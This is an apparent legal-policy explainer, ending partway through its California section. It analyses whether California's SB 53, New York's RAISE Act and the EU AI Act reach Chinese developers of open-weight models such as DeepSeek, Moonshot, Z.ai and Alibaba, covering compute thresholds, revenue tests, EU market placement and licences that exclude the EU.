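# Can California, New York and EU frontier AI laws bind foreign developers of open-weight models?

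## Which laws and which developers are at issue?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the code and training data. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models place safety and disclosure duties on the developers of powerful models. None of these laws exempts foreign companies, but a company in Beijing or Hangzhou may have no staff, office or bank account in California, New York or the EU, and its model may reach users there only because someone downloaded it.

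Whether one of these laws binds a foreign developer depends on both jurisdiction and size. All three laws apply only above certain amounts of computing power, and revenue also matters under the two American laws. A developer below a law's thresholds has no obligations under it, wherever the developer is based.

### How an open-weight release works

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Users can talk to GPT or Claude through an app, but they don't have the model. In an open-weight release, the developer gives users the weights.

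Moonshot's latest release followed the usual order, with hosted access first and downloadable weights later. On 23 October 2026 the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own app, its coding tool and its paid API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). In a launch post on Kimi, its product site, it promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were up on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Before the upload, Moonshot could have altered K3.1 Pro or switched it off, but it cannot do either to copies that others have since downloaded. A developer that wants to limit a model by cutting hacking data therefore has to do so before the upload, as Moonshot did, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin,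 2026).

Once the weights are published, the developer no longer controls what happens to them. Moonshot AI's repository page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives a few lines of code that anyone can use to load the model or serve it to others through their own API. The main obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so most people will use a copy that another company runs. NVIDIA (2026), for example, offers DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its own platform and gives the same release date for that copy as for the weights on Hugging Face. A month after Moonshot unveiled the full K3 system, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) described in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, lets customers retrain K3 on its cloud. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's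 Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the US congressional commission on China. Hugging Face is a New York company, and Chinese models made up 41 percent of its downloads over the past year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

A developer of this kind therefore has two quite different relationships with users abroad. DeepSeek (2026) lists two distribution channels in its model card for V4. API customers deal with DeepSeek under its terms of service and pay it. People who download the weights take them under the MIT License, a short standard permission to use, change and redistribute them, and never need to contact DeepSeek. A regulator has far more to act on in the first relationship than in the second.

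### The three laws

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill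 or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeats California's definitions and most of its duties almost word for word. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large frontier developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and name their owners.

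The revenue threshold matters because, under both statutes, only a large frontier developer faces the attorney general's civil penalties. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation in California, and in New York as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $400 million that trained a frontier model would have to publish its transparency report, but the attorney general could not seek those penalties if it failed to do so.

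The EU AI Act covers far more models, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. It regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) summarises, set an indicative threshold of 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, images or video. The provider of a GPAI model must document it for regulators and for the companies that build on it, and must publish a summary of its training data, subject to exemptions for some openly licensed models. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure throughout its life and notify the Commission.

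The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, but not models released in 2026, unless they count as versions of an older model. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Even if a Chinese developer meets the thresholds, whether the law binds it is three separate questions, because international lawyers divide a state's power over people abroad into three kinds.

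Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule for someone. California's legislature exercises it when it writes a definition of "frontier developer" that a company in Beijing can satisfy. One can ask whether the definition really extends that far and whether a higher law, such as the US Constitution, forbids it. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to judge someone under the rule. In California and New York, this requires a court with personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant and depends on the defendant's contacts with the state. In the EU, this role falls mainly to the Commission, which investigates through its AI Office and can impose fines itself, subject to review by the EU's courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance by collecting a fine, seizing assets or blocking a service.

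The third power is the most limited by territory. A state may often make rules about conduct abroad that has effects at home, but its officials may not act on another state's territory without that state's consent. A New York judgment against Moonshot could therefore be valid but have little effect while Moonshot's money is in Beijing. An order that nobody can enforce today remains valid, however, and it may start to matter once the company wants an American customer, a European subsidiary or a stock listing.

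### Are the models large enough?

Chinese developers rarely publish a total for training compute. They do often publish the two numbers from which outsiders can estimate it, by a standard rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. Only active parameters count because these models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters on any given token.

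DeepSeek-V3 is a good historical case. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This estimate is over thirty times the EU's threshold for a GPAI model, a third of its threshold for systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the American threshold. The hardware gives a rough check. DeepSeek used 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips for 55 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours. At the chip's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. Moonshot's first very large model took a similar amount of compute. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion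 tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

The 2026 models are harder to classify. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three percent below the EU's line for systemic risk, but it leaves out two kinds of computation. The first is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and DeepSeek extended training to sequences of a million tokens. The second is post-training, the later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which counts towards the EU's cumulative total. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and a final version on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis's dashboard, so it had time for more training in between. About another trillion tokens'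 worth of computation would have been enough to cross the line. V4-Pro is probably a systemic-risk model, but nobody outside DeepSeek can show this from the published numbers, and DeepSeek's model card contains no compute figure.

The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot's public summary of the model doesn't give the number of training tokens, which is the other input to the rule. The rule can still show how many tokens K3 would need to pass each threshold. It would pass the European threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, at about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Moonshot used for the much smaller K2. It would pass the American threshold, 10^26, at about 160 trillion, nearly five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. K3 is therefore very likely above the European threshold and, counting only its first training run, very likely below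 the American one.

K3.1 Pro is a slightly less clear case. Moonshot describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", and both state laws count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. If K3 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, its first run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the later stages would have to use more than four times that amount to bring K3.1 Pro over 10^26. That seems unlikely, but it is possible because Moonshot now advertises how much reinforcement learning it does.

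### What a regulator can do without the numbers

When a developer publishes too little, outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, fits a curve between compute and benchmark results for models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate compute for other models. In tests on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25 against a true value of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and now include most leading models. An estimate of this kind could justify opening an inquiry, but it would be weak proof in a contested case.

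The European system depends less on proof. A provider whose model meets the 10^25 presumption must notify the Commission, sometimes before training ends, and estimate the compute. If the provider does not notify it, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider then has to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A designation can therefore be based on what a model can do, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test.

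Neither state statute contains a power like this. Both define the models they cover partly by the use of more than 10^26 operations in training, and an attorney general who sued would have to prove that a model passed that threshold, presumably from records in China. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to consider how far parties other than the developer could verify that they are met. New York gives its regulators more discretion by letting them make rules directly.

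Company accounts help show how long Chinese open models will stay under the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) and its Shanghai rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing over a year and MiniMax spent $141 million. They estimated that only 12 and 23 percent of this, respectively, went into the final training runs of released models. By their method, 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million if chips ran at a quarter of their peak rate and cost $2 per chip-hour, both within the ranges they assume. That is more than either company spent on all its research computing in the year covered by the filings.

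By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were raising much larger sums. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese business press, reports that Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of the year, and that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) and was seeking as much again. Chips are still scarce for these companies, but they now have enough money for one training run above 10^26 operations. If K3 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it used seven times the compute of K2. Another sevenfold increase would put Moonshot's next generation above the American threshold.

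### Revenue, and whose revenue counts

The same analysis, which is the best recent evidence on income, puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August 2026. At least one of the three was therefore earning at a rate above the states' $500 million threshold. But an annualised rate projects recent revenue over a year, while the statutes use gross revenue from the previous calendar year, which is a good deal lower for a fast-growing company. A developer could have had an annualised rate of $700 million in August 2026 and still start 2027 below both states' threshold.

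| Developer | Leading open-weight model | Training operations | Revenue | Known contacts with the US and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (final version August 2026) | About 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Part of the $2 billion that Huxiu gives for three companies | Paid API; weights on Hugging Face; NVIDIA runs a copy |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Undisclosed; above 10^25 if K3 had more than 16 trillion tokens | Part of the same $2 billion | App and paid API; weights on Hugging Face; business users such as Harvey, an American legal-AI company |
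| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Undisclosed; Epoch AI put the older GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25, with low precision | Part of the same $2 billion | Weights open to download; shares listed in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | Qwen series | 7.9 × 10^24 for the older Qwen2.5-72B | Group revenue well over $100 billion a year | Shares listed in New York; cloud data centres in the US and Germany |

The table includes GLM-5.3 because, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it led all open-weight models on a cybersecurity index in October 2026. The contacts in the last column vary widely in strength. Alibaba has property and investors within reach of American and European authorities. For the other three developers, the table mostly shows distribution channels, such as an app, an API or a file on someone else's server.

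Alibaba is also the only company for which the $500 million revenue test is easy to apply, because both statutes count the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates". An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Revenue from Alibaba's shops, logistics and cloud business therefore counts, and the group's total is more than two hundred times the threshold, whatever the Qwen team itself sells. Once Alibaba trains any model with more than 10^26 operations, open or closed, it is a large frontier developer. Even then, its framework and transparency reports would have to cover only its frontier models, so they would not have to cover a smaller open-weight Qwen model.

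Common control could matter for DeepSeek too. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. If he still controls both, the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total.

Minority investors are a harder case. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) describes Moonshot as a company backed by Alibaba. If that backing amounted to control, Alibaba's revenue would count toward Moonshot's and make Moonshot a large developer. Neither statute defines "control". SB 53's definition of an affiliate closely resembles the one in California's Corporations Code, which generally treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. Under that definition, a minority stake is not enough by itself. It could be enough if it came with a majority of board seats or contractual rights to decide the company's strategy. A veto over a sale or a new share issue, which is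 common in venture deals, probably would not be enough.

The RAISE Act indirectly supports this reading. It requires a privately held large frontier developer to list everyone who owns five percent or more of it. The drafters plainly considered minority owners, and chose to require their disclosure without adding their revenue to the total. New York's regulators might still define control more broadly than California's. The same department administers the state's insurance law, which presumes control at ten percent of the voting shares unless the company shows otherwise. An office with power to make rules could borrow that test.

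The point is academic for now, because Moonshot probably has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and by the time it does, its own revenue may well exceed $500 million. If the question did arise, New York's register would be of little help. Only a large frontier developer has to file the list of owners, so a company that denies being one has no duty to file the list that might be evidence against it.

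## When does publishing weights place a model on the EU market?

Most of the leading Chinese open-weight models are large enough to pass at least the lower of the EU's two thresholds, so whether the AI Act covers their developers depends mainly on where they supply the models. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, releases weights by uploading them to an American company's website, and Europeans download them from there. Whether this amounts to placing a model on the EU market depends on three linked definitions in Article 3, the last of which is open to argument.

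### The definitions, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

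A developer that uploads weights under its own name has developed a model and supplied it to somebody. Recital 97 of the Act lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, alongside software libraries, APIs and physical copies. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The open questions are whether the supply is for the Union market and whether it is commercial.

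The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a developer places a model on the market when, for example, it first uploads the model to a public hub or repository "for direct download on the Union market", or first offers it in the EU through an API, cloud service, website chatbot or mobile app. A company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the provider, so the provider of V4-Pro is DeepSeek, not Hugging Face.

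A developer places each model on the market only once, when it first supplies the model, and the best-known Chinese companies probably do this before anyone downloads the weights. Moonshot, for example, usually opens its app and paid API before it publishes the weights. If a customer in Lyon can buy access on launch day, Moonshot has supplied the model in the EU for money, and a free upload two weeks later does not change its status as a provider. Whether the upload itself places the model on the market matters only when the developer sells no access to the model in Europe.

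The definition of provider matters a great deal for such a developer, because the Act makes no one else responsible in its place. When an ordinary product such as a toaster comes from China, EU law also places duties on the importer, a company that European inspectors can reach. Article 3 of the Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots. The chapter on general-purpose models regulates only providers.

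The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But they show how the Commission will enforce the Act, since the Commission has committed to acting on this interpretation. A developer that disagrees would have to wait for a decision against it and then challenge that decision in court.

### A free upload with no European customers

Suppose a company in Shenzhen uploads weights to Hugging Face under the MIT License. It sells nothing in Europe, has no European users on its own platform and advertises only in China. Thousands of European developers download the model anyway.

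Charging nothing doesn't help the company much, because the definition expressly includes supply free of charge. The structure of the Act also counts against the company. Article 54(6) exempts some providers of free, openly licensed models from foreign providers' duty to appoint an EU representative. That exemption would be almost pointless if the Act didn't cover foreign companies that give models away. Article 2(12) also excludes most open-source AI systems from the Act, but the legislators wrote no equivalent exclusion for models.

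There is also a good argument that a company's free release is commercial in the ordinary sense. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the Blue Guide, an activity is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context, taking into account how regularly the supplier provides goods and its intentions. Companies often release free weights to advertise something else. When Tencent launched a preview of its Hy4 model, it announced the open release together with access through its own apps and an API on Tencent Cloud. In *McFadden* (2016), the Court of Justice treated free Wi-Fi as a service normally provided for remuneration where a shop offered it to advertise its goods. That case concerned a different law, but the reasoning carries over easily to a company that gives away weights to win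 API customers.

However, the words "in the course of a commercial activity" must exclude some releases. The European Commission seems to accept this in its published answers to companies' questions, where it says only that an open-source release "can" count as placing a model on the market. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, uses the same phrase, and its recitals treat open-source software as non-commercial if the manufacturer doesn't monetise it. A court might well interpret the phrase the same way in the AI Act. But the same recitals treat a supply as commercial if the manufacturer uses it to monetise other services, so this interpretation would help a charity or a hobbyist more than it would help Tencent.

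The Shenzhen company has a better argument about geography. EU law often requires a trader to target the EU before its rules apply. In *Pammer* (2010), a case on consumer contracts, the Court of Justice held that a trader doesn't direct its activities to a member state merely because people there can open its website. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance applies a similar test to products sold online. By this logic, making a file available worldwide doesn't by itself target the EU. The guidelines' example doesn't settle the point, because an upload "for direct download on the Union market" could mean one that Europeans can download or one that the developer intended for them.

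Still, downloading weights differs from reading a foreign shop's website. A reader in Vienna receives nothing until the shop agrees to deliver, whereas someone who downloads weights there has the whole product, along with the developer's permission to use it, since the MIT License grants rights to any person who obtains a copy. The developer could have withheld that permission from Europeans and chose not to. A court that cared about the purpose of the Act would probably find this enough to place the model on the EU market, at least for a company that releases models regularly and earns money from them somewhere. But the point is untested, and a court that followed *Pammer* closely could decide the other way.

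A university or non-profit laboratory has a stronger defence. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Commission seems to see non-commercial developers as outside the intended scope. It raised its draft threshold for general-purpose models after finding that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits. It judged those examples unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

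### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer with no direct dealings in Europe can still become a provider through another company's product. If an American company builds a Chinese model into legal software and sells it to a law firm in Paris, the guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market at the time of that sale. The Chinese developer is then the model's provider, unless the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover other companies' products that contain the model.

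The European Commission justifies this rule by its purpose, which is to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act. But the rule looks vulnerable as a reading of the text, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and this developer's only connection with the EU is that it did not stop an unrelated party from selling there. If a Chinese company challenged the guidelines in court, it could sensibly start with this argument.

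Tencent (2025) included the required kind of exclusion in its licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image-generation model. A notice in capitals at the top states that the agreement does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent grants rights only for a "Territory" that leaves out those places, and forbids anyone to use, modify or distribute the model outside it. The ban also covers the model's output, so a company in Singapore that used HunyuanImage 3.0 to make pictures for a customer in Milan would break the licence even if the model never left Singapore.

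Tencent could hardly have excluded the EU more clearly in its licence, but wording alone may not be enough. The guidelines discuss exclusion only where a developer first supplies its model to a company outside the EU, not where a person in Milan can download the files from a public repository despite the licence. The Commission could argue that a developer who leaves the download open has supplied the model in the EU, whatever the licence terms. Blocking European downloads would be a better answer to that argument, and Hugging Face appears to have a setting for this. One of its staff, CharlieBoyer, switched on an option called "extra_gated_eu_disallowed" in a test repository named *gated*.

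Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models shows how an EU exclusion can fall short. Meta withheld the licence rights from individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but it allowed Europeans to use other companies' products that contained the models. The Commission requires a developer to close that route into the EU.

Tencent has since abandoned the exclusion for its main language models. Willison noted on 6 July, in his blog post *tencent/Hy3* (2026), that Tencent had released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants rights worldwide. A user in the EU thanked Tencent on the model's Hugging Face page for removing the block. The flagship Hy4 followed under the same licence on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). By dropping the exclusion, Tencent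 gave up its best argument that it had kept these models off the EU market.

When a developer excludes the EU effectively, the duties pass to any other company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, because the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It must then document the training process and publish a summary of the training data, without having had access to either. It would probably also be infringing the developer's copyright, if the weights are protected by copyright. In practice, most companies therefore can't lawfully sell such a product in the EU, which may well be what the Commission intended.

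### What an open-source release saves the developer

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence has fewer duties, as long as the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Article 53(2) exempts it from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and from preparing information for companies that want to build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts it from appointing a representative in the EU. According to recital 102, this is because anyone can inspect an open model, so there is less need to describe it to regulators.

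Two duties remain, because publishing a model's weights discloses little about its training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs from text and data mining by publishers and other rights holders. It must also publish a summary of its training content. Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to every provider that places a model on the EU market, regardless of where it trained the model. So a company that trained its model in China is still supposed to have honoured a French newspaper's opt-out. Whether a recital can extend EU copyright rules to training abroad is disputed, since copyright law is normally territorial.

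The European Commission interprets the conditions for the exemption strictly. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A licence fails if it permits only research or requires large users to negotiate separate terms. Tencent's older licence would fail because of its territorial limits and because it required any company with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a closer case, but it probably qualifies. Its licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name but not to get a separate licence, and the Commission accepts conditions that only require credit. Developers may also restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users.

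A model loses the exemption if its developer charges for it or makes money from it less directly. The Commission's examples include free academic use combined with paid commercial use, compulsory support contracts, and a model that people can reach only on the developer's website, where they must pay or watch advertisements. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts as making money from the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

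Most of the Chinese companies sell API access to models whose weights they give away. The guidelines allow this because nobody has to buy the service to use the weights. The text of the Act is stricter. Recital 103 denies the exemption to models that a company monetises "through the provision of technical support or other services" related to them, and a paid API is naturally read as a related service. The guidelines apply this only to compulsory services. That reading is sensible, since otherwise hardly any commercial developer could use the exemption, but it does not bind the courts. A rights holder who wanted to see a developer's technical documentation would have reason to challenge it.

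Providers of systemic-risk models get none of these exemptions, because openness can replace some paperwork about a model but not an assessment of what people might do with it. Recital 112 adds that compliance measures may be harder to carry out once an open-source model is public. Obligations therefore increase sharply at 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro is so close to this threshold that it could be on either side. DeepSeek must meet every obligation in the chapter for V4-Pro if the model is above the threshold, but needs only a copyright policy and a data summary if it is below and its licence qualifies.

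Tencent's Hy3 was very probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but Hy4 may have reached that threshold. By the usual rule, Hy3, with 21 billion active parameters, would need about 79 trillion training tokens to reach it. Hy4, with 49 billion, would need about 34 trillion, roughly what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU that doesn't qualify for the exemption must appoint an authorised representative before it places the model on the market. The representative can be any person or company in the EU that accepts a written mandate, such as a law firm or a compliance consultancy.

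Under Article 54, the representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must keep a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model's release. It must give the AI Office, on reasoned request, any information needed to verify compliance, and it must cooperate in any action over the model. The AI Office may write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

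For a regulator in Brussels, the main benefit of a representative is that someone in the EU holds the documents and can't cite Chinese law or distance as a reason for not answering. But the representative does not guarantee the provider's conduct. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers and does not mention representatives. The Commission also can't appoint a representative for a company that refuses to do so. A developer determined to ignore the Act would break the duty to appoint one along with its other duties.

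### Models released before August 2025

The extension to August 2027 for models already on the market also covers later versions of those models. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the long initial stage in which it learns from text. It treats everything the same developer later makes from that run as the same model, even under a new name.

The extension covers DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and the later V3.1 and V3.2 on V3's pre-training. Under the guidelines, V3.2 therefore probably has until 2027 to comply, even though DeepSeek released it in December 2025, four months after the duties began. The European Commission acknowledges this, and says outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is new. V4 came from a new training run and gets no extension. K3.1 Pro, like V3.2, is not a new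 model, because Moonshot made it by further post-training K3. The compute used for that post-training counts towards K3's total.

The extension to 2027 is available only for models that were already on the EU market, so a foreign developer that claims the extension for V3 can hardly argue later that publishing V3 never placed the model on that market.

The duties that start in 2027 are somewhat lighter for old models. Providers need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data if they can't, or if recovering information about the original data would take disproportionate effort. They must disclose and justify the gaps.

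### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Open weights make a model easy to modify, and the Commission does not want to regulate every company that modifies one. Under its guidelines, a downstream company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

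Very few companies come close to the threshold. If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modifier would need to use more than 10^25 to cross it. When the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, around one five-thousandth of the higher of these thresholds.

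These substitutes increase the legal risk for companies that build on a model whose developer keeps its compute figures secret, as most Chinese developers do. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, a customer who knows this may use up to 10^24 operations on changes without becoming a provider. A customer who doesn't know it and can't work it out becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^22, a thirtieth of the limit for the first customer.

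A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and complete the full risk assessment.

Compute is a poor guide to some changes that matter for safety. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons, but a modifier with access to the weights can often remove those refusals with very little compute. The general test, which includes a significant change in systemic risk, could cover such a modification, even though the compute used would be several orders of magnitude below the one-third criterion. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, but a company that had relied on the published number would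 have grounds to complain.

### A German firm builds on a Chinese model

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains a language model with 100 billion active parameters, using 3 × 10^25 operations. It uploads the weights to Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 and sells API access worldwide, including to customers in the EU. A firm in Munich downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on two billion tokens of insurance documents and sells the result as a claims assistant under its own brand.

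The laboratory is the provider of a systemic-risk model, so its open licence doesn't exempt it. It must appoint a representative before it supplies the model in the EU. It must also prepare both sets of documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. It must test the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although protecting the weights is useful only until the laboratory publishes them.

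A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 operations. Because laboratories plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to make this estimate before the main training run starts. A foreign company becomes a provider by placing the model on the EU market, so it could argue that it has no duty to notify anyone before release. It can no longer make that argument after release, when the notification is already overdue.

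The Munich firm used about 1.2 × 10^21 operations for its fine-tuning, or 0.004 percent of the original compute. It is the provider of an AI system, the claims assistant, but not of a model. Its duties include telling users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It would face much heavier requirements if the assistant did something the Act classes as high-risk, such as setting prices for life or health insurance. The firm is entitled to the laboratory's documentation and can complain to the AI Office if the laboratory doesn't provide it, but the chapter on models doesn't require the firm to carry out the laboratory's duties.

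Small changes to the facts move the duties around:

| Change to the facts | Beijing laboratory | Munich firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm spends more than 10^25 operations on its changes | Same duties for the original model | Also becomes provider of a systemic-risk model; documents its own changes and assesses the risks |
| The firm sells only the fine-tuned weights, without an application | Same duties | No duties as a model provider, and no AI system to answer for |
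| The laboratory used only 5 × 10^24 operations | Copyright policy and training-data summary, if the open-source exemption applies | Duties for the AI system only |
| The laboratory clearly excludes the EU and sells no access there | Probably none | Becomes provider of the whole model, and breaks the licence |

In the last row, the Munich firm would have to assess the systemic risks of a model that it only fine-tuned and summarise training data that only the laboratory has. The guidelines state this rule for a company that obtained the model outside the EU, so the firm could argue that it doesn't apply to a download in Munich. That argument would help the firm little, because even if the download counted as a supply on the EU market and made the laboratory the provider, the firm would still have no licence to use the model.

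## Do California's and New York's statutes cover a developer abroad?

The EU's AI Act covers a foreign developer only if it places a model on the EU market. California's SB 53 has no comparable condition, because it defines a frontier developer by what the developer has trained. New York's RAISE Act has a broad territorial clause. A Chinese developer whose model passed the compute threshold would probably have duties under both state statutes once people in the two states could use the model. This is untested, and in California the answer may vary by duty.

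### California's definition has no territorial limit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't require a frontier developer to have an office, a customer or a server in California, either in its definition of the term or anywhere else. The closest thing to a "doing business" test is in the whistleblower chapter, which lets an employee seek an injunction in any county where the violation occurred or where the person "resides or transacts business". That rule only determines which California court hears the case.

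Other California laws do specify when they cover companies from outside the state. Under section 23101 of the Revenue and Taxation Code, an out-of-state company does business in California if, among other things, its sales there exceed the lower of a set amount (about $735,000 for 2024) and a quarter of its total sales. Similar tests apply to property and payroll. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers a company only if it operates for profit, does business in the state, handles residents' personal information and meets one of three size tests. It also exempts commercial conduct wholly outside California.

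Such a test would have helped foreign developers of open-weight models. If Moonshot sold $1 million of API access to Californian start-ups in a year, it would be doing business in the state for tax purposes. A developer that only uploaded free weights probably would not be, however many Californians downloaded them, because it would have no sales, property or staff there.

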